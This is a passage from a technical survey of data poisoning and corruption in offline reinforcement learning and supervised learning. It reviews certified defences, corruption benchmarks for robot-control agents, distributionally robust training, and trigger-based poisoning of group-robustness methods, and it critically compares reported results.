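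In simulations on a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, random noise added to the rewards after the attack hurt the defence more than noise added before it, because the algorithm no longer found all the tied pairs. Counting gaps as equal when they differed by up to 0.1, instead of 0.0001, helped with noisy rewards but could hurt with exact ones, because some pairs were then counted as tied by mistake. The defence still beat the target policy in all these tests. An offline learner that estimates each reward from a few records would face the same kind of noise.

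### Environments in which a target is out of reach

The attacker above always succeeds against an undefended learner because it can set the reward of each state-action pair separately. In a linear Markov decision process, state-action pairs can share features, so changing one pair's reward also changes others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition under which an attacker can force a target policy in such an environment with little tampering.

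The learner collects its own data over T episodes and has no regret, meaning its average loss per episode goes to zero. The attacker may alter each reward as it arrives. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if the attacker can make any such learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using alterations whose total size grows more slowly than T.

The test is a convex optimization problem. It looks for altered reward parameters that make a gap g as large as possible, under three conditions:

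- In every state that the target policy visits, the value of the target action exceeds that of every other action by at least g.
- The rewards of the target actions are unchanged.
- The altered parameters respect the same size limit as the true ones.

The environment is attackable if and only if the largest g is positive. The second condition keeps the total alteration small, because the attacker has nothing to change once the learner follows the target policy.

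Suppose a clinic chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose, evenly spaced, and the reward is a linear function of the dose. The medium dose then always earns the average of the other two, so no alteration within the linear model can make it earn more than both. The largest g is therefore zero, and the attacker cannot force the medium dose with only a small amount of alteration. The attacker may still be able to force the high dose, which could be the most harmful of the three, so an environment that protects against one target may not protect against others.

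The negative half of the result also has limited scope. When g is not positive, at least one standard algorithm (LSVI-UCB, an optimistic form of value iteration) resists every attack whose budget grows more slowly than T, but other no-regret learners may not. An adversary who can alter a fixed fraction ε of all rewards, as in the last section, has a budget proportional to T, so the condition offers no protection in that setting.

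Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks involving a car on a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so a neural network first learned an approximately linear representation of each. The representations varied between training runs, and the test could class the same task as attackable in one run and resistant in another. The experiments used 100 representations of each kind per task. Attacks steered the learner to the target in 97% to 100% of cases when the representation was classed as attackable, and still did so in 7% to 12% when it was classed as resistant. The theoretical guarantee of resistance covers only the learned representation, not the original task.

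### Votes from separate parts of the log

Certification drops all assumptions about the attacker's purpose. It checks whether altering r trajectories in any way could have changed what the learner does. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by dividing the log into u parts. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's content, so changing one trajectory never moves another. An ordinary offline algorithm trains a separate policy on each part, and in each state the learner takes the action that gets the most votes from these policies.

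An added or deleted trajectory affects one part. A replaced trajectory can affect two, the part that loses the original and the part that receives the substitute, so it counts as two changes. Suppose that 50 policies vote on whether a car should brake, and 38 vote to brake while 12 vote to accelerate. Each change can at worst turn one vote for braking into a vote for accelerating, which reduces the lead of 26 by two. After 13 changes the vote is 25 to 25. If ties go to braking, the decision withstands 13 added or deleted trajectories, or six replaced ones. If ties go to accelerating, it withstands 12 changes. In general the number is

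K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie.

If at most 13 changes separate the clean log from the altered one, the votes from either log lead to braking, so the learner doesn't need to identify which one it has. But the certificate guarantees only that the action is the same one the clean log would have produced, and that action may be a bad one. If a log hardly covers the right action, policies trained on it can agree on the wrong one by a wide margin.

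Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies withstands at most 25 changes to the log, however long the log is. One of the logs that Wu and colleagues use has 121,892 trajectories, so 25 changes are about 0.02% of it. To withstand additions equal to 1% of that log, the vote would require splitting it into at least 2,438 parts of about 50 trajectories each. The vote gives a strict guarantee up to a small fixed number of changes and no guarantee beyond that, whereas the theory in the last section tolerates corruption of a fixed fraction of the data, with losses that grow with the fraction.

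Counting votes from recent states as well as the current one can make a close decision more robust. Suppose six policies are split three to three in the current state, so that one corrupted policy can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and six for the other, a lead of 30. A corrupted policy can switch seven votes, which cuts the lead by 14, so the decision withstands two corrupted policies instead of none. However, votes from earlier states may not suit the current one. The next table gives results for two Atari games and a driving simulator, with the training data split into 50 parts and policies trained with DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm for such games.

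| Environment | Return with ordinary training | Return, vote on current state | Return, vote over four states | Average K, current state | Average K, four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

In Freeway the player mostly walks straight ahead across a road, so votes from a moment ago remain useful. Breakout and Highway require frequent changes of direction, and there the longer memory ruins the return without making the decisions safer. (The returns in Breakout vary a lot between games, with a standard deviation above 100 for ordinary training.)

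### From certified actions to a certified return

Each certificate covers the action in only one state, so a sequence of them doesn't automatically guarantee the return. If the vote is close in a single state, an attacker may be able to change the action there. The agent then continues through states that the original game never reached, which the certificates along the original path don't cover.

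Wu and colleagues handle this with a search. For a given number of changes K, they follow every action that could win the vote in each state and take the lowest return at the end of any branch. Suppose 24 policies vote for left, 20 for right and six for staying put, and ties go to the attacker's choice. Two changes are enough for right to win. Staying put needs 11, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the other actions. A search with K = 5 would therefore follow left and right but not staying put.

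The search works only if the environment is deterministic, because random transitions would add more branches. Even then, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Wu and colleagues therefore certified returns for only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. Without poisoning, the returns over those steps were 4 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

The search also needs the environment, or an accurate simulator of it, to determine where each action leads. A hospital with only a treatment log could therefore certify actions this way but not returns. A change in the environment invalidates a bound on the return but not an action certificate, which concerns only what the policy does in a given state.

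### Training that no single trajectory can sway

Differential privacy is another way to get both kinds of certificate. It was developed to protect personal data, so that nobody can tell from a published result whether a particular person's record was used. A training method with this property cannot depend much on any one record, so a forged record has little effect. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to offline learning.

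At each training step their method limits how far any single trajectory can move the policy's parameters, and then adds random noise. The trained policy is therefore random. For two logs that differ in one trajectory, and for any set S of policies, the privacy guarantee has the form

probability of S with one log ≤ e^c × probability of S with the other + δ

where c and δ are small, and more noise makes them smaller. If δ is zero, r changes can reduce the probability of any set of policies by a factor of at most e^(−rc). The expected return is an average over policies, so if returns are never negative it can fall by at most the same factor. With c = 0.01, for example, the expected return stays above half its clean value for up to 69 altered trajectories. An altered trajectory counts as one change here, not two.

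To certify actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with independent noise and count their votes. Suppose 90% of policies trained this way would choose one action and 10% another. After r changes to the log, the first share is at least 0.9e^(−rc) and the second at most 0.1e^(rc), so with c = 0.01 the first action stays ahead for up to 109 changes. The actual method also allows for the error in estimating these shares from only 50 policies. Every policy can learn from the whole log, so the number of policies doesn't limit how many changes can be certified, unlike in methods that train each policy on a separate part.

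The log for each game has two million transitions, which make up 976 trajectories in Freeway and 3,648 in Breakout. The next table shows the results with DQN. The certified size is the average number of trajectories that can be altered without changing an action.

| Training | Freeway: clean return | Freeway: certified size | Breakout: clean return | Breakout: certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
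| No noise | 20.1 | None | 385.4 | None |
| Least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Separate parts and votes | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the highest noise level lowers the clean return by a fifth, and the average action is certified against changes to about a tenth of the log. In Breakout, it lowers the clean return by 30%, and the average action is certified against changes to less than half a percent of the log. With C51, another learning algorithm, the return in Breakout fell from 389.3 to 102.7 at the same noise level. Medium noise in Breakout gives the same clean performance as the vote over separate parts of the log. The average certificate is then hardly better than the vote's, although the best-protected states withstand about four times as many changes.

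These figures use Rényi differential privacy, a refined way to track how privacy loss adds up over many training steps. With the simpler guarantee described above, the average for Freeway drops from 102.4 to 20.0 at the highest noise level and from 58.7 to 0.7 at the medium level.

A separate certificate covers attackers who edit single transitions after collection. At the highest noise level in Freeway, the average action withstands 160 such edits out of two million transitions. This is not much more than the trajectory certificate provides, since that certificate already covers any 102 edits, which can alter at most 102 trajectories.

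Liu and colleagues report that their method preserves at least half the return on Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, against 0.008% for the method of Wu and colleagues. The percentages appear to refer to logs of different sizes, 976 and 121,892 trajectories respectively. The counts would then be roughly 70 and ten, a much smaller gap than the ratio of about 900 between the percentages. This is still a clear improvement, and the newer method drops the older one's restriction to deterministic environments and shortened games. But its bound applies to the average over the training noise, so an individual policy can do worse. The method also requires trial runs in the clean environment to measure the return from which the guarantee subtracts.

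The method also works with continuous actions, where voting over a short list of actions is impossible. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clean return fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels. For the middle level, Liu and colleagues compared the certified return with the actual return after they corrupted the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories.

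| Trajectories affected | Return with random rewards | Return with rewards of reversed sign | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The measured returns stay far above the bound. Only two fixed kinds of corruption were tested, so the results don't show whether a better attack could do much more damage or the bound is loose. The bound is probably somewhat loose, because the privacy guarantee covers any effect a trajectory might have on the trained policy and doesn't use how rewards and transitions produce a return.

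## Corruption tests on control benchmarks

The certificates in the last section cover any change to a limited number of trajectories, often a very small share of the log. In corruption tests, researchers damage far more of the data than a certificate could cover. They alter the records in a known way, train a neural-network agent on them and measure its return in the clean environment. These tests can reveal large differences between methods, but only for the kinds of damage the researchers chose.

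### Thirty percent of the records

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for later tests in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They used D4RL logs that another agent had collected while learning to control three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper). They picked 30% of the records at random and altered one of the four parts (state, action, reward or next state). They added uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in either direction to states, actions and next states. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller reward errors did little harm.

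In a second version, which they call adversarial, they first trained an agent on the clean log. They then moved the state, action or next state of the chosen records to wherever this agent's value networks gave the lowest value, again within one standard deviation. For rewards, they reversed the sign.

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of agent. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. EDAC and MSG, two leading methods on clean data, train an ensemble of value networks and rate actions using a low estimate from the ensemble. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log. IQL (implicit Q-learning) copies recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones, and RIQL is their proposed robust version of IQL. The next table shows each agent's average score over the three robots, first under random corruption and then under adversarial corruption.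 As before, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.7 / 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 23.5 / 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 / 6.7 | 38.3 / 21.9 | 20.3 / 26.6 | 7.2 / −0.3 | 17.0 / 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 | 35.5 / 26.6 |
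| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 43.6 / 33.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 / 52.2 | 72.7 / 53.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | 57.6 / 54.0 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

Random corruption reduced behaviour cloning's average score by only 0.4% relative to clean logs, compared with 31.2% for IQL, 61.5% for MSG and 68.5% for EDAC. The 0.4% understates its sensitivity to corruption, because behaviour cloning does not use rewards or next states, so half of the tests could not affect it. Adversarial changes to actions cut its score by half. Its score on clean logs is also low, since it copies good and bad actions alike.

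EDAC, one of the two ensemble methods, has the highest score in the table for random noise in actions. But in a test on Walker2d, both methods were already very sensitive to a 10% corruption rate in states, rewards or next states.

The adversarial changes to states did less harm than random noise for all six methods, and EDAC and MSG also coped better with reversed rewards than with random ones, which suggests that the attack is not strong. It chooses its records at random, targets the value networks of an EDAC agent and ignores the learner's defence. The attack behind the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues instead concentrates on the rarest state-action pair. An adversary with the same budget who knew the defence and could choose the records could do at least as much damage as either the random or the adversarial corruption. The scores are therefore an optimistic guide to performance under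 deliberate poisoning.

The adversarial tests also distort the data in opposite directions. When the attack replaces a good action with a bad one, the record keeps the good action's reward and next state, so the bad action looks better than it is. When the attack replaces the next state with a worse one, a good action looks bad. In the example with ten logged rewards, a worst-case estimate helped against inflated rewards but hurt when the forged reward was low. EDAC's scores of 33.4 and 1.2 fit this pattern, but random noise in the next states hurts EDAC just as much, so the direction of the distortion can't fully explain the scores.

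The test with corrupted next states is artificial in one respect. In a complete trajectory, each record's next state appears again as the state of the following record, but Yang and colleagues altered only one of the two copies. A learner with the whole trajectory could therefore find the altered records by comparing the copies. Yang and colleagues defend the design by arguing that corruption can also occur after a program has loaded the records separately into memory.

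### Why weighted imitation held up

IQL estimates the value Q(s, a) of each recorded action from the recorded reward and the value V(s′) of the next state. It estimates V(s) with an asymmetric regression that leans towards the better recorded actions. Finally, it trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, each with a weight of

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

These experiments use β = 3, so the policy copies an action with an advantage of 0.5 about 4.5 times as strongly as one with an advantage of 0.

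False records can distort these weights, but the policy still learns only from recorded actions. A method that searches for the action with the highest estimated value is not limited to recorded actions, and can choose an action whose value the network has badly overestimated.

An ablation by Yang and colleagues supports this explanation. They corrupted 10% of each of the four parts of the Hopper and Walker2d logs. When they kept IQL's value estimates but replaced the imitation step with a direct search for high-value actions, the score dropped almost to zero, far below that of behaviour cloning. Removing the asymmetric regression lowered the score less.

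They also prove that, apart from ordinary imitation errors, corruption lowers the value of IQL's policy by at most

(2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest reward, M measures coverage, N is the number of records and ζ is the total corruption. The bound goes to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N, but not if a fixed fraction of the log is corrupted by a fixed amount. It is also very loose. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, and the bound is below 100 only if Mζ/N is less than 0.000025. The proof assumes that the learner has already found the correct optimal value function, which is hard to do when the next states are false. The theorem therefore can't account for IQL's scores at 30% corruption, and the ablation is the better evidence.

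### Huber loss and a quantile of the ensemble

IQL was most vulnerable to corrupted next states. On Hopper, with random noise in the next states, IQL scored 1.3. RIQL, a version of IQL with three changes, scored 51.5.

It first normalizes the states by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but here it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

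The second change in RIQL is to fit Q with the Huber loss instead of squared error. A false next state can produce an extreme target, and squared error gives extreme targets a large influence. For an error x and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is x²/(2δ) when |x| ≤ δ and |x| − δ/2 otherwise, so a record's influence stops growing once the size of its error exceeds δ.

For the ten logged rewards, with δ = 0.1, the Huber estimate for action A is 0.411 when the forged reward is 1.0 and 0.489 when it is 0. Action B is worth 0.445, so the learner correctly chooses B in the first case and A in the second. But if the 1.0 in the first case were genuine, the Huber loss would lead the learner to reject A wrongly, as trimming would.

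The supporting theory assumes that the errors in the targets average to zero, so it covers heavy noise but not an adversary who shifts all the targets in one direction. The paper is also unclear about the role of δ. In the formula, a small δ makes the loss close to the absolute error, but the discussion of the experiments describes a small δ as close to squared error.

The third change concerns pessimism. Standard IQL trains two Q networks and uses the lower value. If their errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower value is on average 0.56σ below the true one. This bias enters the next targets and, if it recurs at every step, adds up to about 56σ for γ = 0.99. With corrupted next states σ is large, and Yang and colleagues saw the estimated values diverge downwards.

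RIQL trains three or five networks and uses a chosen quantile of their values. With five networks, the 0.25 quantile is the second-lowest value. The networks' values differ more for corrupted records, so a low quantile lowers the values of these records and the policy copies them less. For Hopper with corrupted next states, the researchers used the 0.5 quantile, the median, which involves no pessimism.

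In an ablation with 20% of each part corrupted, all three changes improved the score, and the Huber loss mattered most. When only one part was corrupted, the Huber loss helped more against false rewards and next states, while the quantile helped more against false states and actions.

RIQL's advantage over IQL also held on logs that were half expert play (95.3 against 81.5) and with random noise twice as large (71.6 against 46.6, on two robots). On AntMaze, a set of navigation tasks with rare rewards, RIQL scored 34.5 and IQL 19.4 at a corruption rate of 20%, while behaviour cloning scored zero. But RIQL's settings, chosen from 24 combinations, differ by robot and type of corruption. A learner with only a damaged log would not know which part was corrupted and could not compare the combinations in the clean environment.

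### Less weight for uncertain records

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TRACER, which keeps RIQL's weighted imitation but estimates a distribution of possible returns for each record instead of a single value. TRACER infers this distribution from the recorded state, action and reward. It also trains additional networks to reconstruct each of these three from the other two and the return.

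TRACER then uses entropy to measure how spread out the distribution is, and divides the record's loss in this inference step by the exponential of the entropy. Increasing a record's entropy by 1 reduces its weight to 37% of its previous value. Unlike the weights of Ye and colleagues, these weights can change in response to an unusual reward.

The most demanding test corrupted 30% of each of the four parts. If the corrupted entries were chosen independently for each part, 24% of the records stayed intact. Averaged over random and adversarial corruption on the same three robots, the scores were 24.5 for TRACER, 20.3 for RIQL, 18.3 for IQL, 16.0 for behaviour cloning and 0.7 for EDAC. TRACER scored about a fifth higher than RIQL, but its score is close to what behaviour cloning gets from an uncorrupted log.

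When only one part of the data was corrupted at a time, TRACER scored slightly higher than RIQL, with 61.1 against 60.0 for random corruption and 58.1 against 56.2 for adversarial corruption. Scores for a single robot often varied by several points between training runs. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. MSG with the weights of Ye and colleagues averages 34.0 under random corruption in the 2023 paper but 27.5 in the TRACER paper, which otherwise repeats the earlier baseline scores.

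Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether entropy distinguishes corrupted records from clean ones by comparing the average entropy of 32 records of each kind. The corrupted group had the higher average more often as training went on. But averages are much easier to tell apart than single records. If the entropy of corrupted records were 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the corrupted group would have the higher average in about 88% of comparisons, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 58% of the time.

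Entropy is also a poor guide if an adversary plants many forged records that agree with each other, because the network could predict them with high confidence. Genuine but rare events might look uncertain and receive less weight. Random noise is the easy case for this method because it makes each altered record wrong in a different way.

### Corruption that continues online

Some agents train on a log and then improve through their own experience. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents with corruption in both the log and the new data. The corruption rate was 30% for the log and 50% for the new data, with random noise of the same size as in the 2023 tests. The agent acted in the clean environment, and its experience was corrupted when it was stored.

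He and colleagues start from policy expansion, in which the agent freezes the policy it learned from the log and trains a second one alongside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the agent usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. They found that corruption gives the frozen policy heavy tails, so it sometimes proposes extreme actions, which makes exploration inefficient.

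Their method, RPEX, adds an amount proportional to (Q − V)/π(a|s) to the score of each proposal, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy proposes the action. If the action looks worse than average, this amount is negative, and it is largest for actions that the policy rarely proposes. The researchers limit the ratio to between −10,000 and 100, so it mainly serves to reject bad proposals. (The total score can fall below zero, so an implementation needs some further rule to turn it into a probability.)

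The next table gives averages over the three robots and five training runs, all starting from RIQL.

| Corrupted part | After the log | Plain online training | Policy expansion | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Average | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

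When states were corrupted, plain online training cut the score almost by half, and RPEX only prevented the decline. Online training lowered the score even though the agent could choose what to sample, because the new data were more corrupted than the old.

RPEX helped most against corrupted actions and rewards. Against corrupted next states, it beat plain online training by only 1.6 points. The rule relies on Q and V, which the agent learns from the same corrupted data, so an attacker who raised the estimated value of a bad action could presumably keep the rule from rejecting it.

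### A vetted reference set

Suspect records are easier to judge when some trusted records are available, for example from supervised test runs. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main log. If the classifier gives a trajectory probability d of being from the trusted set, the trajectory's weight is d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. The policy then learns to copy the actions in the main log using these weights.

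If the classifier is perfect and was trained on equal numbers of trajectories from both sets, this weight is the trajectory's probability under the clean distribution divided by its probability under the contaminated one. Suppose 40% of the log is poisoned and the poisoned trajectories look nothing like the clean ones. Each clean trajectory then has a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and each poisoned one has the minimum weight of 0.001.

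Pandian and Baheri poisoned 20% to 100% of the trajectories for four simulated robots by adding noise to actions or states, shuffling next states, or reversing positive rewards. The trusted set contained 20% of the expert trajectories. The weighted method kept more than 80% of its clean performance at up to 60% contamination, while they estimated with a linear approximation that ordinary behaviour cloning would keep about half. The other baselines, BCQ and BRAC, are older methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions, and both often collapsed.

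The theoretical guarantee is independent of the contaminated fraction α only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α), so a limit of 2 is enough for up to 50% contamination. At 100%, the log contains no clean trajectories for weighting to recover. Yet with poisoned actions on HalfCheetah, the method's return reportedly stayed above 10,000 even at 100% contamination, while behaviour cloning fell to about 2,500. Pandian and Baheri attribute the good results with poisoned actions to the classifier's ability to identify the altered trajectories, but this can't explain the result at 100%, where every trajectory is altered.

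None of the three baselines copies the trusted trajectories directly, so it is unclear how much the learner gains from the main log. Reversing the rewards doesn't change the actions that the policy copies, but the weighted method still lost 10% to 20% of its performance on two of the robots. This may be because the classifier's input includes the false rewards, which leads it to give less weight to trajectories whose actions were fine.

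### The sets behind the defences

The defences in these tests lower value estimates, give suspect records less weight, or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Only some of them amount to optimising for the worst case over an uncertainty set.

Methods that use lower value estimates are the closest to the uncertainty sets in the earlier sections. In EDAC and MSG, the ensemble's networks act as a small set of possible value functions, and the learner uses a low estimate from that set. Like the ensemble of Lin and colleagues, this set accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but not for a false pattern that all the networks learn.

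Reducing the weight of suspect records is closer to repairing the data than to preparing for the worst. The Huber loss of an error x equals the smallest value, over all corrections b, of

(x − b)²/(2δ) + |b|

In effect, the learner can correct each target by b, which adds a penalty of |b| to the loss, and it chooses the correction that makes the total smallest. This is the optimistic double minimization that Blanchet and colleagues describe for contaminated data.

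Pandian and Baheri's weights correspond to the reversed mixture from the first section, which allows a fraction ε of the records to be false and multiplies any record's weight by at most 1/(1 − ε), so a limit of 2 corresponds to ε = 0.5. Distributionally robust optimization would use the worst member of this set, while the classifier uses trusted data to estimate the correct one. TRACER's entropy weights don't correspond to a set with a fixed ε, because there is no limit on how much of the log they can discount.

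Staying close to the recorded behaviour does involve a worst case, but over rewards. The policy that IQL imitates maximizes expected value minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the recorded behaviour. This penalty is equivalent to an adversary who can lower the value of any action, but loses more by doing so for actions that are common in the log. For β = 3, the penalty for always taking the same action is 0.23 if that action makes up half of the records in its state, and 1.54 if it makes up 1%. A forger who adds records of a bad action reduces the penalty for it, just as forged records shrank the radius for the delivery robot's towpath.

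None of the four papers includes an agent trained with a dynamics uncertainty set in its main comparisons. Yang and colleagues, for instance, classify Shi and Chi's work as protecting agents that learn from clean data against changes at test time. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence of how agents trained with such sets handle corrupted logs.

The uncertainty set would probably be too large. When noise alters 30% of the next states, a total variation ball needs a radius of about 0.3 to contain the clean transitions. Even the contamination set of Wang and Zou with R = 0.3, which lies inside that ball, has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.69. The agent would plan about three steps ahead instead of 100, which is very little for a robot that has to keep its balance. A Wasserstein ball would suit this noise better, because the average shift over all records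 is only 0.15 standard deviations in each dimension. It would work less well against a forger, because moving a few records a long way can require a much larger radius.

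## Poisoned training data and later shift at the same time

The corruption tests evaluated each agent in the environment that had produced its log. A hospital's program might instead be trained on a treatment log with forged entries and then used on older patients at the second hospital. A single worst-case set could cover both problems if it were large enough to contain the second hospital's distribution despite the forgeries. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label or number from examples, and its predictions don't affect which examples it receives next.

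### A Wasserstein ball around a poisoned log

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, supplies the main argument for a single set. Each record is genuine with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from an unknown poison distribution. If a Wasserstein ball around the log contains the clean distribution, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the loss on clean data. A learner that keeps the worst case low therefore also limits its loss on clean data, and it doesn't need to know which records are false or what the attacker wanted. Later shift fits the same argument. By the triangle inequality, the ball contains the deployment distribution if its radius is at least

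sampling error + ε × (distance between the clean and poison distributions) + size of the shift

Farokhi's proof covers the first two terms. The sampling error shrinks slowly when each record contains many numbers. With 12 numbers per record, it is proportional to n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many records. The poisoning term grows with how far the attacker moves the records. Moving 5% of the records by a distance of 100 requires a radius of 5, and the ball then also contains distributions in which every record has moved by 5.

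Suppose a patient's outcome y always equals a measurement x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner predicts y as wx and minimizes the average absolute error, so the right slope is w = 1. If the ball allows changes in x but not in y, the worst-case error is the average error plus ρ|w|. On clean data, the learner keeps a slope of 1 when the radius ρ is below about 0.8, the average absolute value of x, and sets the slope to zero when ρ is larger.

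Now an adversary adds 100 to x in 5% of the records. Ordinary training on this log gives a slope of about 0.002, and training with the required radius of 5 gives a slope of exactly zero. The guarantee holds, because the clean error of 0.8 is no higher than the worst-case error, but the learner ignores x, which predicts the outcome perfectly. Deleting the records with x above 10 would have recovered the right slope. If the adversary had added only 2, a radius of 0.1 would have been enough and the slope would have stayed at 1, but ordinary training would have given the same result.

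If a policy's rewards lie between 0 and 1, a forged reward differs from the true one by at most 1, so the radius never needs to exceed ε to cover forged rewards. There is usually no such limit on how far a forged state can be from the true one.

Farokhi tested a simpler version, which replaces the worst case with an upper bound that penalizes large coefficients. He used data on wine ratings, house prices and incomes, and poisoned them by replacing features with random numbers or falsifying labels. The penalized models did better under heavy poisoning, but they did worse on the wine data when it was not poisoned. Farokhi compared several penalty strengths instead of calculating one from the radius, so the results support the penalty more than the guarantee.

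### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

Divergence balls, such as the KL ball, have a different weakness, which is that they can give false labels extra weight. In supervised learning, their worst case puts more weight on records with high loss. This helps when the deployment population is a subgroup of the training population. If the group makes up a share α of the data, its average loss can't exceed the average over the worst α of all records (the CVaR), so the learner can bound the group's loss without knowing who belongs to it. But false labels also cause high losses. If 2% of the labels are wrong and all of them fall among the worst tenth of the records, they receive a fifth of the weight in the CVaR at α = 10%.

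In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained small neural networks on 5,049 records and measured accuracy for men, women, white people and people of other races. Both the CVaR and χ² versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and in the worst group. DRO's accuracy also jumped up and down during training, although its training loss fell steadily.

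They then removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under an ordinary model. On the remaining data, both versions of DRO became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, while DRO became much less accurate and unstable again. The label-flipping result is better evidence than the cleaning result, because the cleaning removed a fifth of the data for being hard to predict and may have removed correct records of unusual people.

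### Poisons that resemble a minority

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested for this confusion with planted examples. They studied methods that try to raise a model's accuracy in its worst group without group labels. One of these methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data that contain 50 or 100 copies of each example the first misclassified. JTT gives more weight to examples that are hard to fit, as a worst case over a ball does, although it doesn't compute that worst case.

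One of the datasets was CelebA, with 162,770 training photographs of faces. The task was to recognize blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.9% of the images. In one attack, 1% of the training images had a white square near a corner and a false label. JTT selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images for copying. Adding the square to test images then made the final model misclassify 97.7% of those it otherwise got right. When the researchers kept the poisoned images in the data but prevented JTT from copying them, this figure fell to 0.3%. Accuracy in the worst group was about 79% in both cases. On Waterbirds, a smaller set of bird photographs, the same intervention reduced the attack's success rate from 20.4% to 0.5%.

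Another attack adds mislabelled examples to lower accuracy on one chosen group. The next table shows its effect on CelebA, where damage is the relative drop in that group's accuracy.

| Poisoned share | Damage, ordinary training | Damage, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
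| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

When 2% of the training data is poisoned, the attack does almost 50% damage to the attacked group under JTT, and JTT loses nearly all of its advantage on the worst group. The attack hardly affects ordinary training, but ordinary training performs poorly on the worst group throughout.

The white-square attack succeeded 97.7% of the time when it started from images in the group that was easiest to learn, but only 0.1% when it started from images of blond men. A wrong label on an easy image makes the image look hard, so JTT copies it. The attacker doesn't need to know the groups, though, because attacks that used images from one class, without regard to group, still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

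Defences against poisoning have the opposite fault of removing minority examples along with the poisons. EPIc, which repeatedly removes examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of any others, stopped the white-square attack on a tenth of CelebA. But accuracy in the worst group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers used the true group labels to stop EPIc from removing blond men. On Waterbirds the loss under the same attack was only 3.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Running a defence and a group method together didn't solve the problem. A strict defence removed so many minority images that too few remained for the group method to use, and a lenient one left enough poisons for the group method to amplify.

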